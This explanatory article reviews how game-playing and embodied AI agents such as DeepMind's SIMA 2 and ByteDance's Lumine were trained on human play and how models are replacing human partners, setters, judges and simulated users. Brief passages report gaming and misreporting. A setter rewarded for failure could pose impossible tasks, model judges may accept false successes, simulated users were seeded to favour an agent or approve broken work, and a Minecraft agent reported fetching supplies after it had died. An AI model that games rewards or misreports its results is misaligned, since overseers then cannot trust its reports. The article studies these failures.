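| Baker and colleagues, web video | About 70,000 | Passive video |
| NitroGen, web video | 40,000 | Passive video |

Baker and colleagues got the most out of their paid hours. They paid contractors about $40,000 to play, and used that play to train a network that infers a player's inputs from video. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, which works out to about 57 cents of paid play per labelled hour. They estimated that 100 hours of play, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results.

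The labelling network needs little data because its input includes images from after each action as well as before it. If a door swings open in the next image, for example, the player probably just clicked on it. An agent has to choose the click before the door moves. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling network was about 100 times as data-efficient as a network trained to copy the contractors directly.

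The agent trained on the labelled video made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play before further training, while contractors made 5.44. With reinforcement learning, it learned to make diamond tools, which take proficient players more than 20 minutes. But the researchers had searched for videos of people playing alone, so the recordings have no setter whose requests an agent could learn to follow.

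ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained its Game-TARS agents on about 20,000 hours of play, then on about 2,000 hours in a further stage. More than half of the gameplay data, by volume, came from people who said what they were thinking as they played. This adds language without requiring a second person. Some players stopped to talk, so much of their reasoning was attached to moments when they did nothing. The developers had to filter and rewrite these thoughts so that they led to actions.

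For *Lumine*, also from ByteDance, contractors started the game *Genshin Impact* from the beginning and played through its first region, which took about 30 hours each time. The developers tracked which skills appeared as the amount of training data grew:

| Skill | Hours of play |
|---|---|
| Picking up nearby objects and approaching characters | Under 100 |
| Basic combat and using menus | About 1,000 |
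| Navigation and puzzle mechanics | More than 1,800 |

These thresholds presumably refer to recordings before filtering, because only 1,731 hours remained afterwards. Even at the highest level, the agent recognised parts of puzzles but often could not finish them, partly because each type of puzzle was rare in ordinary play.

Benefiting from more hours also required a larger network. A version with 2 billion parameters got worse at the game's tasks after about 1,200 hours, although its training loss kept falling, while one with 7 billion kept improving. Some of the extra play also taught the bad habit of walking past characters without speaking to them, as players often do. An agent that skipped this stage of training was slightly better at approaching characters when asked.

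*Lumine* needed far less human labelling to follow instructions. Annotators sorted 165 hours of play into 38 kinds of activity, and the developers used those labels to train a program that labelled the rest of the play. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote instructions for moments when players switched activities. After training on the resulting 200 hours of instruction data, the agent succeeded at more than 80% of simple tasks in each of four categories.

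Even so, 165 hours of labelling might not have been enough to replace the Playhouse recordings. *Lumine* began with a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of web data, whereas DeepMind's agents had to learn words from their recordings. *Lumine* was also tested more narrowly, on 141 tasks its researchers chose, while setters in the Playhouse came up with 778,808 different wordings. Still, DeepMind's team expected in 2022 that starting with models trained on internet data could significantly reduce the data it needed, and *Lumine*'s results support this for short, familiar tasks.

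Human hours are more expensive with robots because each hour also requires a machine. The Playhouse team noted that participants at computers could produce data comparatively quickly, while a physical robot might need an operator with specialised hardware. The 16 robots in the *Learning while Deploying* experiment produced about 60 robot-hours per session, only partly under human control. They would need about 430 sessions to match the length of the Playhouse recordings.

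## How well the agents handled new words, objects and worlds

DeepMind's agents almost never encountered the same situation twice, because the rooms and houses were randomly generated, with furniture and toys in new positions each time. Researchers learn more about generalization by leaving something out of the training data, such as a combination of colour and object, a word or a whole game, and then testing the agent on it.

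### The orange duck

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind randomly picked one combination of colour and object, the orange duck. The researchers deleted every episode whose room contained one, even if nobody had mentioned it. This removed about 23,000 episodes, roughly 4% of the data. They also kept orange ducks out of the rooms where the agent practised, but left in other orange objects and ducks of other colours.

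They then gave the agent two scripted requests: "Lift an orange duck", in rooms that also contained ducks of other colours, and "What colour is the duck?", in rooms where the only duck was orange. The agent did almost as well on both as an agent trained on all the data.

The colour question is the more convincing of the two tests. No duck in the remaining recordings was orange, so an agent that relied on people's usual answers about ducks would have named another colour. To answer "orange", the agent had to combine what it knew about ducks with what it knew about the colour of other toys.

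However, the Playroom makes this unusually easy to learn. Its program assigns colours at random, so an agent sees many combinations of colour and toy. Outside a simulation, colour and object are harder to separate because they often go together, as with yellow and bananas. This agent had also practised identifying the coloured objects in view with the help of the game engine's records. DeepMind expected other combinations to give similar results but tested only this one.

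### Skills that carry over between requests

Practice at one kind of request also helped with others. In the experiment on positioning objects, an agent trained on only an eighth of the positioning episodes reached 7% of full performance. Adding training episodes for all the other kinds of request raised this to 60%, which was better than an agent trained on all the positioning episodes and nothing else.

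This makes sense because an agent can learn most of what it needs to put a duck near a chair from requests to lift things or bring them over. Those requests also require it to recognise objects, walk to them and pick them up. Only the last step, letting go in the right place, is specific to positioning. Across the six scripted tasks, an agent trained on every kind of request did at least as well as agents trained on a single kind.

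The agents trained on the extra requests also had far more data in total, so the experiment shows that training on other requests helps, but not that varied recordings are better than an equal amount of recordings of one skill.

### Learning a new noun and a new verb

Words that never appear in the training data are much harder for an agent than new combinations of familiar words, such as "orange duck". *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that MIA, the 2021 agent, could not handle new nouns or verbs without further training. DeepMind measured how much human data MIA needed to learn one new noun and one new verb.

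DeepMind tested how much new data MIA needed to learn the noun "drum", an object that had not appeared in the Playhouse before. People recorded sessions of themselves interacting with drums, and DeepMind continued training MIA on different amounts of these recordings. It then asked the agent to lift a drum and to name its colour. The agent reached its best performance with less than 12 hours of new recordings.

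Before training on the verb "clear", as in removing everything from a table or shelf, MIA could not do the task at all. After training on about one hour of demonstrations, it came close to the best possible performance.

At the usual Playhouse rate of about four requests every five minutes, 12 hours would contain around 570 requests and one hour around 50. The verb probably took less data because it named a series of actions MIA could already perform: pick something up, carry it away, put it down and repeat. For the drum, the network had to learn what a new object looked like from different distances and angles.

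These are small amounts of data compared with the 25,800 hours in the Playhouse dataset. They show that a network that can already see, walk and grasp needs relatively few examples to connect a new word to those abilities. But if every noun needed its own 12 hours, 1,000 nouns would take 12,000 hours. Recording several new objects in the same session would presumably reduce this.

DeepMind collected the recordings first and then trained MIA on them together with the original dataset, so the experiment does not show that MIA could learn a word while somebody was teaching it. A person who introduced a drum to MIA during a session would have found it no better at recognising drums at the end. The hours measure how long people spent making the recordings, not how much training the network received, and it can go through the same recording many times.

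Mixing in the old data also matters, because networks trained only on new material tend to lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The original recordings presumably protected MIA against this. An agent that kept learning this way would have to store its old data and train on it again whenever it learned something new.

### Words the agent knows from text

The first SIMA agent, SIMA 1, had the same limitation as MIA. It learned language from scratch, so it could follow only instructions that used the vocabulary of its gameplay recordings. DeepMind built SIMA 1's successor on Gemini, which had already learned from large amounts of text and images.

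*SIMA 2* describes an agent whose gameplay training was all in English but which also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Given emojis of an axe and a tree, it chops down a tree. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it walks to the red house. It can also respond to a sketch of a tree drawn on the screen.

DeepMind presents these as demonstrations, without success rates, so they don't show how reliable the agent is. The words were also absent only from the agent's gameplay training, since Gemini's earlier training had included tomatoes, axes and German many times. A test using an invented name for an unfamiliar object would be closer to MIA's test with the drum.

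### Leaving out a whole game

Abi Raad and colleagues tested how well SIMA 1's abilities carried over to a world it had not trained in. For each of seven games and research environments, they trained a separate agent without that world's recordings. They compared each agent with a specialist trained only on that world, and with an agent that received no language.

Agents new to a world almost always outperformed the agent without language, and in some worlds they matched or beat the specialist. They could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill", and could sometimes pick out an object by its colour. Conventions that games share, such as using the left mouse button to grab or interact with things, also helped them.

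Specialists and newcomers could get equal scores with different strengths. Specialists were better at actions particular to their game, while newcomers were better at common skills they had practised in many other games. A test with more questions about navigation and colour will therefore favour newcomers. This partly explains their strong results in WorldLab, a research environment whose tests include many such general skills. WorldLab also runs on the same engine as DeepMind's other research environments, and some of the WorldLab specialist's training data came from outdated versions of the environment.

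The worlds were not always completely new, either. SIMA 1 processes images with networks that DeepMind had first trained and then adjusted using recordings from some of the games. An agent that had never learned to act in a game might therefore still use an image network trained on pictures of it.

*Goat Simulator 3* avoids this problem because the image networks had not trained on it. The agent new to the game still did about as well as the specialist. However, the specialist was a fairly weak baseline because DeepMind had relatively little data for the game, and the researchers had to stop the specialist's training early to keep it from memorising the recordings.

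The newcomers' lead over the agent without language is therefore the more useful result, because it shows they used the instructions rather than just doing what players usually do.

SIMA 1 also used a technique called classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the instruction. The network calculates a score for each possible action twice, once with the instruction and once without, and combines them:

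score = *s*(image, language) + λ[*s*(image, language) − *s*(image)]

If λ is 1, an action that scores 3 with the instruction and 1 without it gets a final score of 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. An action that scores 3 either way stays at 3, so the agent becomes less likely to choose something it would have done regardless of the instruction. Without this adjustment, SIMA 1 did noticeably worse in the three research environments where DeepMind tested it.

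### SIMA 2 in familiar games

DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in seven commercial games and three research environments. It tested the agent in the same ten worlds, but started it from saved positions that were not in the training data. SIMA 2's success rate was double SIMA 1's, both on tasks that people judged and on tasks that a program checked.

The news report *Google’s SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act* gives SIMA 1's success rate on complex tasks as 31% and people's as 71%. If these figures come from the same tests, SIMA 2 succeeded about 60% of the time. The people in DeepMind's comparison had already played the games while recording training data.

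SIMA 2 came closest to human players at interacting with things and managing objects, and was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in *Valheim*, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it and make split-second decisions. People also did much better at these tasks when DeepMind removed the time limits.

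### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

DeepMind kept two games, *ASKA* and *Minecraft*, out of SIMA 2's training. *ASKA* is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. In *Minecraft*, DeepMind used 50 tasks from MineDojo, an existing collection, and ran each in 15 different settings. These tasks involved fighting, gathering materials and making tools.

In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic things, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed two of the 50 kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 of them at least some of the time.

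DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1 by more than 10% in each game. This presumably means percentage points, since SIMA 1's scores were so low that a 10% relative gain would hardly be noticeable. SIMA 2 was still far from reliable. Before it had practised in *ASKA*, it succeeded at less than a quarter of a separate set of tasks in that game, as scored by Gemini.

To judge how hard the tests were, DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played *ASKA* or Minecraft. It gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules, and counted only their first attempts. The players succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 tasks in *ASKA* and 19% on 16 tasks in Minecraft. DeepMind concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the performance of a person new to the game.

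This is a fair description of only the first few minutes. People learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners, so DeepMind had to use first attempts. SIMA 2 needs further training to make lasting improvements like this. When they failed, people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often searched in the wrong places.

Neither *ASKA* nor Minecraft was entirely unfamiliar to SIMA 2. It had trained on *Valheim*, which, like *ASKA*, is a survival game with a Norse setting, where players collect wood, cook food and build shelters. Minecraft looks very different from the training games, but so much has been written about it that Gemini probably knew many of its rules. *ASKA* is a better test of what the model could not have learned from reading, because the game only became available in June 2024.

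In one example, SIMA 1 had seen campfires in its training games but struggled to find one in *ASKA*, where they look different. SIMA 2 looked around, noticed something in the distance that might be a campfire, walked over and reported that it had found one. SIMA 2 could also read unfamiliar menus and choose the right button from the text.

### Further from the training games

DeepMind also tried SIMA 2 in *The Gunk*, a story-driven game about cleaning up a polluted planet with a handheld suction tool. Following a person's instructions, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, at which point the researchers ended the test. It climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of gunk. Nothing in its training games worked like the suction tool, but when the words "absorb" and "hold" appeared on the screen, the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

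The person decided what to do next, so this is weak evidence about whether SIMA 2 could have finished that part of the game alone. It does show that the agent could turn a request into the right actions in a game with new rules.

The tests least like SIMA 2's training took place in worlds created by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates an interactive scene from a description or an image. The researchers generated realistic towns and landscapes and asked the agent to go to particular places in them. These scenes were new, so they could not have been in its training data. The agent could find its way to many of the targets, although it had trained only in video games and research environments. DeepMind gives examples from this first test but no success rates.

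The researchers regard these results as early evidence that training in games could eventually help robots. Genie 3 changes how the world looks, but the agent still moves through it with a keyboard and mouse. Unlike a robot, it doesn't have to balance, control the force of a grip or deal with a motor that responds late.

Julian Togelius, a researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and pointed out that earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He was open to the idea that this work could help robotics, but said the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

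DeepMind designed and ran all of these tests itself. When it announced *SIMA 2* in November 2025, it gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers. Tests by outsiders in games they chose themselves would be stronger evidence, because a company that selects the held-out games can, even unintentionally, select ones that suit its agent.

### What made the difference?

SIMA 2's improvement in new worlds could have come from training in more games, having more human data or being built on a pretrained language model. DeepMind changed several of these at once. It replaced SIMA 1's network with Gemini, had the agent write out its reasoning, added dialogue written by Gemini and used reinforcement learning. It also trained the agent in *Space Engineers*, which was new to the project, and in two games left out of SIMA 1's training.

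Some comparisons narrow down the causes:

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 and single-game specialists | Number of worlds and amount of data | SIMA 1 did 67% better on average |
| SIMA 1 with and without pretrained image networks | Pretraining, and the type of image network | Pretraining helped overall, with a clear benefit in four of seven worlds |
| SIMA 2 and Gemini Flash-Lite, the model it is built on | Training on gameplay | Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time, far below SIMA 2 |
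| SIMA 2 and SIMA 1 | Almost everything | SIMA 2 did about twice as well in familiar games, and over 10 points better in new ones |

SIMA 1's advantage over the specialists was statistically significant in all seven worlds, which shows that recordings from other games are useful. But SIMA 1 trained on each specialist's recordings plus those from every other game, so it had both more worlds and more data. To separate the two effects, DeepMind would have to train agents on the same total number of hours, drawn from one game, three games or ten.

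The test of Gemini without gameplay training is easier to interpret. Flash-Lite scored 3.2% in the ten worlds where SIMA 2 trained, and the more capable Gemini Pro scored only 7.0%, even though the researchers had put considerable effort into writing prompts to help the models produce valid actions. A model can evidently know a lot about an object, such as a campfire, without being able to walk to it using a keyboard and mouse.

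Language models do better when other software handles perception and movement, as in the simulated home that Farag and colleagues used. SIMA 2 has to identify and locate each object from the screen image, and gameplay recordings are a large part of how it learned to do so.

The pretrained language model is still the most likely reason that SIMA 2 did better than SIMA 1 in *ASKA* and Minecraft. SIMA 1 had trained on many of the same games but still failed to recognise a campfire that looked different. SIMA 2's successes in those two games depended on reading menus, recognising objects and knowing what a task involved, all of which Gemini had learned before it saw any gameplay. Training on a few more games seems unlikely to have had the same effect.

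That conclusion is an inference, because DeepMind does not report how Gemini did in *ASKA* or Minecraft without gameplay training, or how SIMA 2 would have done without reinforcement learning. Testing an agent built on Gemini but trained on only one game would be especially informative. If it did nearly as well as SIMA 2 in *ASKA*, developers could save most of the cost of recording people in many games.

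Gameplay training also weakened some of what Gemini had learned before. After training, SIMA 2's scores were lower than the original model's by a relative 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a set of difficult science questions. DeepMind considers these losses modest, and mixing the gameplay with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on kept them from being larger. Still, losing much general knowledge would hurt an agent that relies on it in new worlds.

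### Long tasks and short memory

Most of these tests involved short tasks. DeepMind acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been reached. The agent also has difficulty controlling the keyboard and mouse precisely and understanding complicated 3D scenes.

SIMA 2 has a short memory because it has to respond quickly while the game keeps running, and processing a longer history would slow it down. This could contribute to its poor searching in unfamiliar games, since it may lose track of where it has looked and go back to the same place. The short memory also limits how people can instruct SIMA 2, which on its own generally follows the immediate request and makes less use of what the person said earlier.

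DeepMind partly solved this by adding Gemini Pro, which is slower than SIMA 2 but better at reasoning. Gemini Pro processes the recent video at regular intervals and sends SIMA 2 an instruction for what to do next. It also writes a summary that is included in its next input, so information can last longer than SIMA 2's memory.

In one demonstration, a person told the combined system to do the opposite of everything they said. When the person said "Go right", it went left, and when asked to close the inventory, it opened it. In another, the system built a campfire by following a diagram, which meant collecting wood and stone, finding the right menu and placing the fire. It also played a guessing game in which it explored the world and asked questions to identify an object the person had in mind.

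In these examples, one language model does part of the setter's job by breaking a person's request into short instructions that an embodied agent can carry out. They are individual cases, so they don't show how often the combination works.

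## Replacing human partners with models

When Gemini Pro directs SIMA 2, a person still has to make the request. In the Playhouse, people also demonstrated the actions, took part in the conversation, judged the results and taught the agent what words mean. Developers have since tried to use models for each of these jobs.

### Setters trained by imitation

Unlike a replayed setter, a model that plays the setter live could answer questions and ask for new things. In a first test of this idea, described in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind trained the network it used for solvers to copy human setters instead. It then stopped training the setter and used reinforcement learning to train a solver that interacted with it.

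In live sessions with people, this solver did as well as one that had practised with setter replay, but it did significantly worse on the 162 scenarios that DeepMind had taken from sessions in which people tried to challenge an agent. The researchers suspected that the hardest requests caused the gap, so they also tested both solvers on their older, easier scenarios, where the two did equally well.

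DeepMind did not establish why the learned setters prepared solvers poorly for hard requests. One likely reason is that hard requests contain more details that the setter has to get right. In one of the 162 scenarios, a person asks the agent to hit a candle with the pillow to the left of an aeroplane in the living room. To make this request, a setter has to have noticed all three objects and know where they are. If a learned setter independently got each detail right 90% of the time, a request with one detail would be feasible 90% of the time, but a request with five would be feasible only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A replayed request rarely has this problem, because the person who made it was looking at the same house.

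The setter also had the same kind of network as the solver, so it probably confused the same objects. Because it learned by imitation, it made the kinds of request that people usually make, about as often as they do, and it was not trained to target the solver's weaknesses.

Rewarding the setter whenever the solver fails would not fix this, because the easiest way to earn that reward is to request something impossible, such as eating the fruit in the pantry. The most useful requests are those the solver fulfils about half the time, since a yes-or-no verdict carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. To find them, the setter needs information about which requests are possible in the environment and how well the solver is performing.

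### What Gemini took over in SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* explains that the agent writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The same network, Gemini Flash-Lite, can therefore also reply to the user or reason in words before it acts.

The gameplay still came from people in what the developers call bridge data. Each example starts from a recording of a player successfully carrying out one instruction, and Gemini Pro adds thoughts and dialogue that fit the player's actions and what was visible at the time. Some examples show the agent correcting an error, following several instructions in turn or answering a question about the scene. Others include moments of inactivity after a task, so that the agent learns to stop.

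In this data, a person supplies the actions and Gemini generates the dialogue. This is much cheaper than recording two people in conversation, but the dialogue is the model's approximation of how users and agents talk to each other.

People did more of the work in the next stage, reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction and a program to check the result. Contractors suggested most of the tasks, and the developers found more by running the checking programs on recordings of human play. When a program detected that a player had completed something, the developers paired that moment with a nearby saved point to make a new task. For practice at answering questions, they used random screenshots from the recordings, along with questions and answers that people had suggested.

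### Practice without people

DeepMind then tested whether SIMA 2 could improve in a new world without further demonstrations. A Gemini model sets a task that should be achievable from the game's current state, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video of the attempt. The developers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the process. Unlike the imitation setters of 2022, the task-setting model can use the agent's results to focus on the agent's weaker skills.

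The first experiment took place in *ASKA*, the Viking game that DeepMind had left out of SIMA 2's training. To test the scoring and practice separately from the setting of tasks, the researchers used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, opening a menu and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of them at first. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played *ASKA* for at least a few hours. Because it had practised these same tasks, the result does not show that it could apply the skills elsewhere.

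In the second experiment, Gemini chose the tasks, and the researchers told it to focus on skills that help a player advance, including gathering resources, crafting and building. SIMA 2 had trouble with *ASKA*'s crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games, until Gemini gave it extra practice. The researchers then set the tasks themselves and gave the trained agent an hour to get as far as it could. It built a shelter and got much further than SIMA 2 had before practising Gemini's tasks. This is the more convincing result because the agent could use skills learned from a model's requests to carry out a person's, although that person was one of the developers.

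A third experiment used worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more on Gemini's 100-point scale. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

The table shows who did each job:

| Job | Playhouse agent, 2022 | SIMA 2, main training | SIMA 2, practice in *ASKA* |
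|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of tasks | Setters | Mostly contractors | Gemini, or a fixed list from people |
| Demonstrating actions | Solvers | Players | Nobody |
| Supplying dialogue | Setters and solvers | Mostly Gemini | Nobody |
| Judging success | Raters and a reward model | Programs | Gemini |
| Teaching the meaning of words | The recordings | Mostly Gemini's earlier training | Mostly Gemini's earlier training |

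The approach in the last column still depends on people. The developers calibrated the judge to human preferences and decided which skills counted as progress. The agent also began with abilities it had learned from human play, and without them it would rarely have succeeded at anything.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses a similar loop. A vision-language model lists tasks that an agent could attempt from a saved point in a game. The agent gets up to five attempts of 50 steps each, and after a failure the model writes a hint for the next one. The model judges each attempt by describing the recording in sections, without reference to the task, and then deciding whether the agent succeeded. This order probably reduces the risk that knowing the task leads the model to report a success that didn't happen. Such errors matter because every attempt the model accepts goes on to the next stage of training.

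### Demonstrations without players

Some developers have replaced the solver as well. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote small games, each designed to teach a particular skill. For each game, it also wrote a program to check success and a scripted expert to demonstrate the task. The expert can read the game's internal data, such as the exact positions of enemies, but acts through the keyboard and mouse like any player.

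The researchers also make sure that the tasks depend on the instruction. In one game, the same scene comes with an instruction to shoot either all the red targets or all the blue ones. If an expert that shoots the blue targets also succeeds when the instruction is to shoot the red ones, the researchers discard the game.

A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 150 hours of these demonstrations, succeeded at 69.6% of tasks in Minecraft tests. A version of Game-TARS trained on about 22,000 hours of gameplay, much of it human, succeeded at 64.5%. The smaller dataset's model also had the highest average score in five games that run on an engine it hadn't trained on, but Game-TARS did better in the shooting game Doom. The two agents started from different pretrained models, so their scores don't isolate the effect of replacing human play with scripts.

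Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon did better than either in Minecraft, at 82.7%, and Liu and colleagues had given it no game training. A year earlier, Gemini Pro without gameplay training had succeeded at only 7.0% of the SIMA 2 tasks. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the newer result makes it less certain that developers will keep needing large collections of human play to teach basic control.

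Other researchers use a small number of human recordings to get an agent started. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, trained two models to copy 6,044 recordings, then had them practise in 16 synthetic games with programmed rewards. Minecraft was not one of the 16, but the researchers used it as a test:

| Success on 300 Minecraft tasks | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
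| Before training on games | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| After copying people | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| After practice in synthetic games | 38.3% | 41.1% |

The smaller model gained almost nothing from copying alone and nearly 28 points from practice, while the larger model gained about equally from both. Copying may still have helped the smaller model by preparing it to practise, but these results don't include a version that practised without copying first.

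A program can check the outcomes of all these tasks, and none requires the agent to work with anyone. A model that replaces a person also has to behave like a human partner.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Researchers have studied this substitution most closely in customer service, where developers often test an AI agent by having a language model, called a simulated user, play the customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were still scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order.

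Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent was the same throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, and most of the general-purpose models made its job easier than people did. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, wrote differently from the human customers:

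| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their details all at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers were more likely to politely suggest trying something else. An embodied agent that practised only with such partners would get little experience of ambiguous requests, such as "put the ball in the box" when there are two balls.

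These habits are hard to correct with better instructions. When the researchers told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Different groups of people score 92.7 on this index when compared with one another. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or characters did not close the gap either.

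Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that results also depend on which model plays the user. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one simulated user and 75.9% with another. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated user to tasks it always completed. On these tasks, the agent's average was 50% with the simulated user, by design, and 45.2% with participants in the United States.

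The agent's average success rates with the simulated user and with people are close only because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed with the simulated user. It succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from only five runs per task, and a few unlucky runs would make a task look harder than it is.

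The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user also predicted results less accurately for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the first. Developers who tested the agent only in simulation would not have discovered that it succeeded less often with these speakers.

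Models also rate conversations differently from people. In the study with 451 participants, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher marks than people did for sounding human and for being worth using again, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. Participants' judgments differed even more from the results of τ-bench's programmed check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People aren't always right, since a customer cannot see the company's database and may be satisfied with an agent that booked the wrong flight. Success is easier to judge in the Playhouse, where a setter can usually see whether the pillow is on the bed.

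Existing methods for screening out unrealistic simulators are also unreliable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as changing its goal or telling it to favour one agent. Of three existing evaluation methods, two detected six of the faults and one detected five. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users told to approve broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, though they designed it after seeing where the others failed.

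### Learning to cooperate without human data

An agent can also learn to cooperate by training with partners that aren't meant to imitate people. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Fictitious Co-Play and tested it in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare and serve food together. An agent that practises only with a copy of itself may learn habits that no one else shares, such as always leaving the onions on the same counter. The researchers instead trained a group of agents separately and saved each one at several stages, so the group included both clumsy and skilled players. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them.

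Although this agent had never learned from human play, it scored higher with human partners than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred playing with it. In this game, training with a wide range of artificial partners prepared an agent for people better than training with one imperfect imitation of them.

The method is harder to apply to the Playhouse. Players in *Overcooked* share a score, have only a few things to do and coordinate by moving around the kitchen. Agents that learned only from one another would have no reason to develop English or to agree with people about what "near" means. An agent that follows spoken or written requests has to learn the language from people, either from recordings or from the text used to train its language model.

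Language models now cooperate with each other over much longer periods. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents did so in just over 27 hours, with no human input. They divided up the work, exchanged 229 messages and retrieved one another's belongings after some of their 605 deaths. One agent burned to death and a second later reported bringing back supplies, and another agent pointed out the contradiction.

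The run cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or roughly $5 per agent for each hour of play. OpenAI had paid its human Minecraft players $20 an hour. But these agents acted by writing programs and reading text, without seeing the screen. All four used the same model, so they probably understood each other more easily than they would have understood a stranger who joined halfway through.

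### Which human hours can be replaced

These results support the view that agents needed live human data only temporarily. DeepMind's work on Go is a precedent. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself and surpassed all earlier versions of AlphaGo. Training for agents in virtual worlds is also moving away from live human data, since scripts can now supply demonstrations and language models can supply vocabulary, dialogue and tasks.

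However, the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas only people can judge whether a ball is "close to" a box, or whether an agent should have asked which ball the person meant. The customer-service studies show that models are still poor substitutes for people. Both studies tested typed conversations about orders and bookings, so the gap could be smaller or larger in a shared 3D world. Nobody appears to have made the equivalent comparison there since DeepMind tested learned setters in 2022.

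The scaffold view therefore seems right about most of the human hours but wrong about some of the most important ones. Demonstrations took up most of the human time in the early projects, and they are the easiest part to replace. Checking an agent with people takes far less time. The Playhouse recordings used about 51,700 person-hours, enough for some 280 of DeepMind's live tests. The study that compared 451 people with simulated users recommends a similar division, in which developers compare agents broadly in simulation and then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If it does not, developers will need new human data to correct the agent, so the number of hours saved depends on how often the simulation is wrong.

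DeepMind is giving models more of the partner's role and leaving live players until last. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton still presented SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent. DeepMind has since previewed Genie 4. Its generated worlds can include characters that hold conversations in real time, according to the French-language news report *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*. Gemini 3.8 Flash acts in these worlds, breaking goals into steps and checking whether each step worked.

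DeepMind will begin its research in *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of players share one universe, using an offline copy without human players. It will then move to a related game, *EVE Frontier*, to study how people and agents can share a lasting world. DeepMind says it would consider introducing agents to live players in *EVE Online* only once the agents' capabilities are mature.

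## Could developers supply a childhood's worth of interaction?

Where models can't yet replace a human partner, developers have to supply people, so it matters how much human interaction a learner needs. Children are the obvious comparison. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that its recordings, "measured crudely in hours", are about as long as the part of childhood in which people become fluent speakers.

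### Hours awake

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 4,380 waking hours a year, or 21,900 by the age of five. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025), which models why young English speakers leave out words such as "I", uses published sleep times for each age instead, and its figures add up to about 20,600 hours.

The Playroom recordings took 18,700 person-hours, or 4.3 years of a child's waking life, so the 2020 comparison is reasonable if both players' time is counted. But a child experiences a conversation from one side, and so does the agent, which learns from what the solver saw and did. The solver's time alone comes to 9,300 hours, or 2.1 years of waking life, an age at which most children are only beginning to put words together.

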